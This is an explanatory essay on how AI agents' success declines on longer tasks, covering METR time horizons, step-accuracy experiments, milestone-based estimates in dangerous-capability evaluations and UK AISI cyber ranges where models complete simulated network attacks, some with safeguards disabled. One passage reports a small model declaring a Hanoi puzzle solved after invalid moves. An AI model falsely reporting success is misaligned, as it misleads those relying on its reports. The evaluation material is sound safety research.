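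A constant hazard rate should produce steeper curves than these. Near the 50% point, an exponential is as steep as a logistic curve with a slope of about 1.4, and its slope approaches 1 only on very short tasks. Errors in the task lengths could also flatten the exponential enough to match, but they would have to flatten it more than Hilton's prediction. On this measure, Hilton's prediction is closer to the observed curves.

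The models also give different predictions when a task doubles in length. If an agent succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a constant hazard rate implies that it will succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks, while Hilton's model implies a third. Hilton's figure is higher because, in his model, success in the first hour shows that the agent is probably strong enough for the second. A quarter would be the better guess for two unrelated one-hour jobs, but METR tries to exclude tasks that are only bundles of separate jobs, and the same skills often determine success in both halves of a coherent project.

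Ord replied to Hilton that it was odd to compare only the largest values. He thought it more natural to suppose that an agent faces a series of challenges of varying difficulty and must pass them all. His own model would then be the special case in which all the challenges are equally hard, and Hilton's would resemble the opposite case, in which one hard challenge decides the outcome. Hilton agreed that neither model was perfect. Agents recover from small errors, which Ord's constant hazard rate ignores, and they sometimes fail at parts easier than the hardest one, which Hilton's model ignores. Hilton thought the best model would treat longer tasks as having both more steps and harder ones, but that METR's data was too noisy to support the extra parameters.

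### What the shape of a curve can settle

Hilton's curve and Ord's original idea are closer than they look. Suppose that every task has a constant hazard rate λ, so that success on it falls as e^(−λ*t*), but that λ differs from task to task. If low rates are common and high rates are rare, in the pattern known as an exponential distribution with an average of 1/*h*, then the average success at length *t* is

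∫ e^(−λ*t*) × *h* e^(−*h*λ) dλ = *h*/(*h* + *t*)

where the integral runs over all values of λ from zero upwards. This is exactly Hilton's formula. The same data would therefore fit equally well if every task were a row of steps that an agent must all get right, or if nothing mattered except the hardest part. Nor is this a quirk of one formula. Some mixture of constant hazard rates reproduces every Weibull curve with *k* below 1 and every logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, so nearly all of the curves that researchers have fitted to METR's agents are compatible with rows of steps.

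If METR's task lengths are roughly right, step accuracy can't be the same for all software work, because agents succeed at tasks several times longer than their horizons far more often than a single accuracy would allow. A looser version lets step accuracy vary between tasks. This mixture of constant hazard rates can only make success fall more slowly than an exponential, so a faster fall, with *k* above 1, would have refuted it. That result would have meant that agents get worse as tasks get longer, perhaps because they lose track of what they have done. Hamilton found no such case, although a wide enough mixture could hide a moderate decline of this kind.

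Even where *p*^*n* fits, *p* has two possible meanings. It can be the chance that an agent gets a step right on a given try, so a second run might succeed where the first failed. It can also be the share of all kinds of step that the agent can do. Long tasks then fail more often because they are more likely to include a step the agent can't do, and every run fails at that step. Both meanings give the same curve, but repeated runs of the same task can distinguish them. METR's runs on the same task have the same outcome more often than its curves predict, so a good part of the failure on long tasks seems to come from what the tasks contain, and less from chance slips.

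Human time may also be a poor measure of the number of steps in a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as human time rises from two to 30 minutes. If the number of steps grew in proportion to human time, a 30-minute task would have 15 times as many steps as a two-minute one, and an agent that passed 60% of the shorter tasks would pass fewer than one in 1,000 of the longer ones. Either the extra minutes add few steps that can go wrong, or the longer tasks in this range have easier steps.

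A researcher can't tell from a success rate alone whether a task has more steps or harder ones. An agent with a step accuracy of 99% completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time. Its success rate falls to about 50% if the task grows to 69 steps of the same difficulty, or if the ten steps become hard enough to lower step accuracy to 93%. If the two harder versions take a person equally long, they appear at the same point on METR's chart. To tell them apart, the researcher has to know the number of steps and the agent's accuracy on each.

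## Experiments that build long tasks from known steps

Sinha and colleagues built a task out of near-identical steps that a program can check one by one. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common English words a value between −99 and 99. In every turn it receives one word, looks up the value, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm", worth 88, and "coach", worth −31, the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

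The model doesn't need to plan, because each word determines its next step, and the dictionary in the prompt contains the knowledge it needs. Sinha and colleagues call the remaining work execution, meaning carrying out a plan that someone else has provided. They can lengthen the task by sending more words while each turn stays almost the same. The main change is the size of the total, which typically drifts into the hundreds over 100 turns.

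They score each run in two ways. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model's latest change to the total is right, even if the total was already wrong. A model that has reported 50 instead of 57 and then receives a word worth 10 gets credit for answering 60. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, which is what the independent-steps model predicts.

### How many turns the models lasted

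The main experiment used seven models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3. They had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. The larger models then stayed accurate for more turns, although extra knowledge was of no use in the task. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Failing half of the runs within 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. At a constant 99%, it would take 69 turns for half of the runs to fail.

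The first turn is easier than the rest because the total starts at zero and the model only has to copy a value from the dictionary. Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of a step separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up values without keeping a total and at adding two numbers, even over long runs. When they received the values directly and only had to keep the total, their accuracy declined slowly. Looking up a value and updating the total in the same turn was clearly harder than any of these.

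A model's accuracy on a step is therefore specific to that step, and researchers can't infer it from how well the model does the step's parts. The same caution applies to METR's atomic actions, which test each small decision on its own.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) follows up this work with Qwen3 models of the same sizes and scores the components of a step instead of whole turns. It compares its results with an experiment by Pai and Xian (2026), in which models carried information through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. Those models had to track the current round implicitly, and they lost count. In the Qwen3 follow-up, the count was written down, and the models did not lose track of it. Some of the difficulty of a long run may therefore depend on how the task records its current state.

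### Planting mistakes in the history

Turn accuracy fell as the runs got longer, which contradicts the assumption that step accuracy is constant. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. The growing conversation history might make each step harder regardless of what the history contains, or the model might do worse because the history contains the model's own earlier mistakes.

To separate the effect of past mistakes from the effect of a longer record, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, a drop in accuracy since the first turn can't come from past mistakes. If more of the answers are wrong but the number of turns is the same, any further drop must come from the mistakes.

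When the record contained no mistakes, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though larger models lost less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of planted mistakes rose, even in these three. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

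Self-conditioning can't make a flawless run less likely, because it starts only after the first mistake. Suppose a model gets 99% of turns right until its first mistake and 90% afterward. It completes 50 turns without an error about 60% of the time, the same as it would without self-conditioning. Its accuracy at each turn, averaged over runs, still falls to about 95.5% by turn 50, because a growing share of the runs contain a mistake. Multiplying the 50 average accuracies together would wrongly predict a flawless run only 23% of the time.

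So self-conditioning matters most in tasks where an agent can still succeed after a mistake. In those tasks, the agent's chance of success depends on what it does after an error, and self-conditioning makes further errors more likely.

### What reasoning before answering changed

The Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before each answer. In this mode, planted mistakes had no visible effect on accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training for this mode rewards success at the task, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more independently.

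Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models told to do this still did worse after planted mistakes, although the test was less clean because the researchers had to invent the earlier reasoning as well as the earlier answers. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total because the last answer contains everything the model needs, but it would fail in a task where an early discovery matters much later.

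Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues sent many words at once and searched for the largest number of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table shows the failure rate per step that would produce each result if steps were independent and equally hard.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Implied failure rate |
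|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Large models that answer at once | 6 at most | 1 in 27 at best |

These are models from 2025. The long chain separates failure rates that METR's 66 atomic actions are too few to tell apart.

Results also depended on how the steps were divided into turns. The researchers kept the total number of steps fixed and varied the number per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse when the steps were spread over many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with very few or very many steps per turn and badly in between. A single figure for step accuracy therefore can't fully describe a model, even in this very simple task.

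### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Three months before Sinha and colleagues' paper, a team at Apple published a more pessimistic account of long chains. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum.

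The models had to write out the full list of moves, which a simulator then checked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode solved the five-disk puzzle (31 moves) almost every time. The accuracy of reasoning models began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves), and none solved the puzzle beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, though they could have written much more.

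The success rate would not fall so steeply if every move had the same independent chance of error. A model that completes 31 moves 95% of the time would then complete the 255 moves needed for eight disks about 66% of the time, and the 1,023 needed for ten disks 18% of the time. Its first mistake would typically come after more than 400 moves. Yet Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first mistake usually came at around move 40. With ten disks Claude got past 100 moves, but with 12 it failed before move 50. With a constant error rate, the position of the first mistake would not depend on the number of disks.

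The researchers then put the solution method into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. The collapse still came at about the same problem size. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps. Sinha and colleagues agree that the models failed to carry out the steps, but they object to calling this a failure of reasoning, because the models had followed the right plan for many moves before they made a mistake.

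Critics argued that the test itself caused some of the failures. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens (fragments of words and numbers). A 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves, which leaves fewer than two tokens per move, so these models couldn't have written it out. Larger versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, were impossible. The player has to ferry pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three.

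In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Their main result holds despite both objections, because models had room for about 250 tokens per move in an eight-disk solution and already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The researchers also tested whether randomness in how models choose words caused the failures. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles with this randomness and none without it.

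*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises a different objection. It reports a preliminary test in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The comment also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while some puzzles with much shorter solutions require searching through many possibilities.

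Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study reasoning, which a program would bypass. But for a measure of autonomy, a program is a good answer. METR's agents can write and run code, so an agent given this puzzle in METR's suite could generate a million moves with a few lines of code. The number of steps in a task therefore also depends on the tools the agent has.

The Hanoi format also gives the model no feedback. In one run described in *BeyondBench* (2025), a small Qwen3 model working on seven disks made 22 correct moves, then put a large disk on a smaller one. It continued with invalid moves until move 63, about half the number required, and declared the puzzle solved. An agent with a working simulator would have received an error at move 23.

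### A million steps without an error

Five months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) described a system that solved the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning. They measured roughly one error in 1,000 moves, and at that rate a single chain of moves would usually go wrong before move 700.

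A fresh call of the model makes each move. The call receives the rules, a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call. No call receives the rest of the history, so past mistakes can't influence the model in the way Sinha and colleagues found.

The system also asks for each move several times and compares the answers. It keeps asking until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, and then uses that answer. If the model is right with probability *p* each time, and its errors are independent and always produce the same wrong answer, the vote chooses correctly with probability

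1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The worst case is when every error gives the same wrong answer, because different errors split the wrong votes. At 99.9% step accuracy, small changes in the required vote lead greatly affect results on the 20-disk puzzle.

| Required lead *k* | Chance of a wrong move after voting | Chance of solving all 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
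| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, so the system needed at least three answers for each move, or more than three million in all. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total number of answers grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. At 99.9% accuracy, raising the lead from three to four would be enough for a billion steps and would increase the number of answers per step by about a third.

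This works only if each call makes very few moves. A vote needs answers that match exactly, and at this accuracy a call that makes 1,000 moves gets them all right 37% of the time, while one that makes 10,000 does so about once in 22,000 tries. The expected cost therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Voting also relies on errors being independent. In an early test on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong in two separate runs. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format reduced these shared errors. When answers ran past about 700 tokens, the error rate jumped from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten.

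If the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting can correct random errors, but it doesn't help with steps that the model can't do. On METR's tasks, repeated runs of the same task by the same agent mostly end the same way, which suggests that voting would help less there than it did with the disks.

Sinha and colleagues had less success with voting. They sampled several answers from Gemma3-12B in each turn and took the most common one, but this barely lengthened its runs. Their voting rule was simpler, and the sampled answers were all based on the same growing record, so they were probably less independent. Each step was also harder, since the model had to look up a value and add it without writing anything down.

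Meyerson and colleagues also found that accuracy on a single move changed very little with the number of disks. The individual moves of a large puzzle are therefore not much harder than those of a small one, at least for a model that is given the strategy and the current position. Although the two Hanoi studies used different models, this result makes it likely that the collapse in Shojaee and colleagues' experiment came mostly from having to track the disks through a long output.

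### Newer models on longer sequences

The models in these experiments date from 2025, and later ones are much stronger. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests two models released in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which each event has to trigger the next. Scores still fell as the number of stages grew. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Fable 5.1's score fell by a similar proportion when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold.

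The scaffold made a considerable difference. GPT-6 Astra's performance declined least when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold for programming. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that researchers generally find it hard to separate a model's reliability from that of the software around it. It adds that no theory can yet predict how performance declines over long tasks.

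The 3D scenes are a weaker test of composition than the running total or the disks because their stages differ, so a scene with 13 stages may contain harder stages as well as more of them. The results do show that even the strongest models' performance still declines steeply as tasks get longer, at least on some kinds of work.

### Failures in METR's open-ended tasks

In METR's longer tasks, the agent has to work out the steps itself. Kwa and colleagues read a random sample of failed runs by two agents and assigned each to one category. One agent used the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and the other used o1, OpenAI's first line of models that reason at length before they answer.

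| Main reason for the failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plan or wrong choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic at a crucial point | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up early, or submitting without a check | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 39% of its failed runs, compared with 6% for o1. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it resembles the results of the planted-error test, where models that reasoned first were no longer affected by their past mistakes. Kwa and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have become better at adapting to mistakes.

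But the two agents used different scaffolds as well as different models. METR ran GPT-4 in a simple scaffold that carries out whatever command the model writes. For o1, it used Triframe, which has the model propose six commands at each step and score each one twice, then runs the command with the highest average score. By design, three of the six do not take the current plan into account. Triframe could well break a loop by itself. The failures also came from different tasks, since o1 could do many of the easier ones.

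Other agents often repeat their mistakes too. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and looked for cases in which earlier mistakes led to more of the same. They found this pattern in roughly 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant). These are rough judgments made by hand, and an agent may repeat a command simply because it can't find a better one, so only the planted-error test shows that mistakes cause further mistakes.

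An error can also make later errors less likely. For example, an error message led METR's agents to open the instructions for an unfamiliar programming interface. In the running-total task, the model gets no sign that it has made a mistake, so a mistake can only do harm. The independent-steps model doesn't account for errors making later errors more or less likely.

Relatively few of the failures METR recorded look like the single slips that Meyerson and colleagues corrected by voting. The closest category is wrong reasoning or arithmetic at a crucial point, which accounts for 6 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 7 of o1's 32. In most of the others, the agent chose a bad plan, stopped too soon or failed to change course. An agent that submits its answer before reading all the relevant files may have correctly carried out every step it attempted.

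The million-step system could not make that kind of mistake because its designers had decided what counted as a step, written the strategy into every prompt and fixed the number of moves in advance. Beyond that strategy, each call needed only the position of the disks and the last move. In debugging, the next step depends on what earlier attempts revealed, and several different edits may be equally right, so a vote based on exact matches would often produce no winner.

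Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution but not what they call insight, the work of finding a plan. In preliminary experiments, they had models divide problems into smaller ones and vote on the divisions, and the results were promising for multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be broken into steps small enough for this method. So far, near-perfect steps have produced a near-perfect long task only where people had worked out the steps beforehand.

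## Long tasks cut into separately scored steps

When researchers divide a realistic long task into steps and score each one, they can multiply the success rates to estimate how often the agent would complete the whole task. This helps when complete successes are too rare to measure directly.

### Multiplying steps that depend on each other

Suppose a task has three steps, A, B and C. The chain rule of probability gives the agent's chance of completing all of them:

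P(whole task) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is exact as long as every successful run completes the three steps in this order. The steps can differ in difficulty and depend on each other. The independent-steps formula, *p*^*n*, is the special case in which every factor has the same value. P(B given A) is specifically the agent's success rate at step B when it starts from the states in which it leaves the work after step A, with each state weighted by how often it occurs.

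Researchers often start the agent from a prepared state instead, with the earlier steps already done neatly. A hypothetical bug fix shows how this can go wrong. The agent has to reproduce the fault, write a repair and get all the program's tests to pass. It reproduces the fault in 800 of 1,000 runs. In half of those, it leaves a tidy state, with one short test that triggers the fault. In the other half, it leaves stray edits in several files. From a tidy state, the agent completes each later step 90% of the time. From a messy state, it writes a working repair 50% of the time, and when it does, it gets all the tests to pass 40% of the time.

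| Step | Tidy runs that succeed | Messy runs that succeed | Success rate in the agent's own runs | Success rate from a prepared tidy state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | 400 | 400 | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 80% |
| Write a repair | 360 | 200 | 560 of 800 (70%) | 90% |
| Pass all the tests | 324 | 80 | 404 of 560 (72%) | 90% |
| Whole task | | | 40% | 65% |

With the tidy state, the product of the success rates is 65%, although the agent completes only 40% of its runs. A prepared state can also make the estimate too low, because an agent that starts from somebody else's work has to read code it would already know if it had reproduced the fault itself. If this lowered the two later success rates to 60% and 70%, the product would be 34%.

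Steps can also depend on something that no prepared state captures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a hidden condition, fixed at the start, determines whether the agent's attempts all succeed or all fail. If the condition is favourable 10% of the time, separate tests of two steps will each show 10% success. Multiplying those rates gives 1% for completing both steps, but the agent actually completes both in 10% of its runs. An early choice between a good and a bad approach could have a similar effect.

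*When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) compares four pairs of models to measure the effect of training on example conversations in customer support. Training clearly improved the models' predictions of the next action when the history came from a reference conversation. But when the models had to continue from their own history, the researchers found no completed workflow that required tools, at any model size. Part of the test accepted only the exact tool calls in the reference, so it may have rejected some valid alternatives.

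### Two ways to estimate a rare success

These step-based estimates come from work on dangerous capabilities, where even a small chance of success can matter. If an agent succeeds at a task in 1% of runs, a researcher who makes 100 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no success. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for estimating such low success rates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues later tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024).

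The milestone method divides a task into subtasks that the agent must complete in a set order. The researcher starts the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, measures its success rate there, and multiplies the rates to estimate its success rate on the whole task. Suppose a task with a 1% success rate consists of two milestones that the agent passes 10% of the time each. In 100 attempts at each milestone, the agent should succeed about ten times, compared with about once in 100 attempts at the whole task. The standard error of the estimate falls from about one percentage point to less than half a point.

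When an agent can't pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues use the expert best-of-N method. Each time the agent has to act, the model proposes *N* options, and the researchers sort them by how probable the model considers them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first option that seems to make progress. If that is option number *i*, the method puts the agent's chance of getting through this action alone at

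1/(*i*(*i* + 1))

This gives 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The product over all the actions is the estimated success rate for the task.

### How the estimates compared with whole runs

Højmark and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on ten tasks, each with two to eight milestones. In one task, the agent had to debug a script and use its output in a mathematical problem. In another, it had to solve a puzzle in each of a series of text files to find the next file. The researchers ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times.

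Phuong and colleagues had started their agents from human-written solutions to the earlier milestones. Højmark and colleagues instead started each attempt from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, which is closer to what the chain rule requires.

The whole runs received two scores. The strict one required the right answer at every milestone, in order, and the other depended only on the final answer.

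| Task | Milestone estimate | Measured, every milestone in order | Measured, final answer only | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program | 36% | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| Marathon pace | 18% | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 67% | 72% | 76% | 14% |
| Secret Santa | 32% | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
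| Food sales | 77% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square | 25% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 56% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Double then double | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Average | 44% | 46% | 58% | 3% |

The milestone estimates came close to the strict scores. For nine of the ten tasks, the measured rate fell within the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. But when only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low for all ten tasks, and seven of the measured rates fell outside the intervals.

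The multiplication therefore worked reasonably well, and most of the error came from the choice of milestones. The method counts only runs that follow the designer's route, but agents often reached the right answer without passing every milestone in order. In the Freon task, 91% of runs ended with the right answer, but only 58% also met the strict standard.

Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which each subtask depends on the one before, which should have favoured the method. They expect a larger bias in realistic work. Someone debugging a large program can often fix the faults in several orders, so any fixed sequence leaves out valid solutions. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this bias makes an agent look safer than it is.

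The estimate also depended on the starting state. In the agent-script task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. When the researchers reran the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose about 40-fold, from 0.1% to 4.3%. The measured strict rate of 1% comes from a single success in 100 runs, which is too little data to tell which estimate was better.

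The expert best-of-N estimates were too low for every task, usually by a large factor, even though Højmark and colleagues left out the assisted runs that failed, each of which would have counted as zero. The estimates were low because the formula never gives an action more than a 50% chance, however easy the action is. In the "double then double" task, the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on through eight milestones. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, or about 1/256, which is what the formula gives when the expert accepts the first option eight times in a row.

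Adding a trivial final action to a task, such as printing "hello world", would at least halve the estimate but barely change the real success rate. An easy task with many actions can therefore get the same score as a hard task with few. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no general formula could convert these scores into accurate success rates.

A milestone estimate also depends on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that has failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and ask how many more attempts it could make before a researcher could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing is at most 1%. Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, that confidence holds for at least 169 more attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, their method supports it for only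 ten, because the agent no longer needs four successes in a row.

Software work is often closer to the second case, because an agent's files usually survive a failed command. The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared states, and the milestone tests don't check this assumption.

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, scores long cyber tasks by counting the steps a model completes. It uses ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt an attack without harming real systems. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026)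 explains that the steps form nine milestones, which mark a model's progress towards the final objective.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole range, in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16.

The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave an earlier count of two of ten for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models reliably, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

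Under pass/fail scoring, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a much weaker model that got stuck near the beginning. Counting the steps each model completed shows the difference between them. The Decoder describes a chart of AISI's results in which older models such as GPT-4o stop making progress early, even when they can produce more text. Partial credit can therefore show that models are getting closer to finishing a dangerous task before any of them does.

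Scoring steps separately can also show whether an agent failed at a step or never reached it. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), which examines agents on long security tasks, found that most of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash happened before it had anything to reuse, which made it seem bad at reusing what it had obtained earlier in the task. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher needs two rates for each step: the pass rate across all runs and the pass rate among runs that reach the step. If 20 of 100 runs reach a step and 18 of them pass it, these rates are 18% and 90%.

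### Unequal steps and blocking steps

A model that completes an average of 16 out of 32 steps may have done more or less than half of the work, because the steps need not take equally long. AISI's estimate of 20 hours applies to the whole range. If one step took a person ten of those hours, a model that completed the other 31 would score 97% with half of the work left.

The average also does not show how individual runs ended. In the April test, Mythos Preview averaged about 22 steps over ten attempts. Three runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, and none of the ten may have ended near 22.

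These figures suggest that some of the later steps are harder than the early ones, though there are too few runs to rule out chance. If all steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a model that finishes 30% of the time would complete about 12 steps on average in its unsuccessful runs, but Mythos Preview completed about 18. Under the same assumptions, a model that averages 16 steps would finish about one run in five, but Opus 4.6 finished none of ten. Some runs may also have ended because the model reached the limit on text. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

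A single hard step can keep a model from reaching the steps after it. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that control industrial equipment. The version of Mythos Preview tested in April got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

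In a case like this, a researcher can start the model after the blocking step and measure the remaining steps separately. That would show whether the later steps are also too hard, but it has the same problem as the bug-fix example. The prepared state may be tidier than the one the model would have left, or it may lack information the model would have gathered on the way.

### Routes the designer did not plan

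A step score assumes that the designer knows which steps a solution needs. *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks in scientific imaging, gives some evidence of how often this assumption fails. It scored each agent's plan and separate functions, as well as the complete program. Opus 4.6 passed five of the seven tasks for which its plan and functions were both correct. It also passed three of the 22 tasks for which both were wrong, because it sometimes reviewed and repaired its work. Those three successes show that a correct plan and correct functions were not necessary steps.

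Some designers allow for more than one route through a task. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, organises its multi-step scenarios as trees of conditions and dependencies. Its paper *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or deal with errors from their own actions. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 single-problem challenges at least once, but its average success rate on the multi-step scenarios was 59%. The difference overstates the effect of sequencing, because a single-problem challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in just one of several attempts.

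AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a newer range that has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route through the network. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two Astra models found their own routes and solved the range in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. Without a planned route, designers can't list all the necessary steps in advance, so the final result becomes more important than the step count.

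Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. However, a setup error gave both models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so these success rates apply only to that level of access. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

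## What the measure says about autonomous work, and what it leaves out

The Astra models' success rates hold only for the access they had at the start, and METR's time horizons likewise depend on the test conditions. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should complete, without help, about half of the software tasks that take a skilled newcomer around 12 hours, provided the tasks resemble METR's. In those tasks, the instructions make clear what counts as finished, the agent can reach nearly everything it needs, and a program can score the result.

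Much paid work differs from the benchmark's tasks. Kwa and colleagues list the main differences in their paper, and Witkin builds the first part of his critique on that list. Automatic scoring limits how open-ended a task can be and how much judgment it requires. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, a single mistake rarely has severe consequences, and the surroundings mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Whether he is right depends on how much these differences affect agents' success, and METR tried twice to find out.

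### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors, features they expected to make real work harder than a typical test task. A task gets one point for each factor it has, such as the possibility of an irreversible mistake, a need to coordinate with others in real time, or surroundings that change while the agent works. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks average 3.2 points, and none scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

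Agents did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each extra messiness factor lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. If an agent passes 60% of tasks of a certain length with two of these factors, it should pass about 36% of equally long tasks with five.

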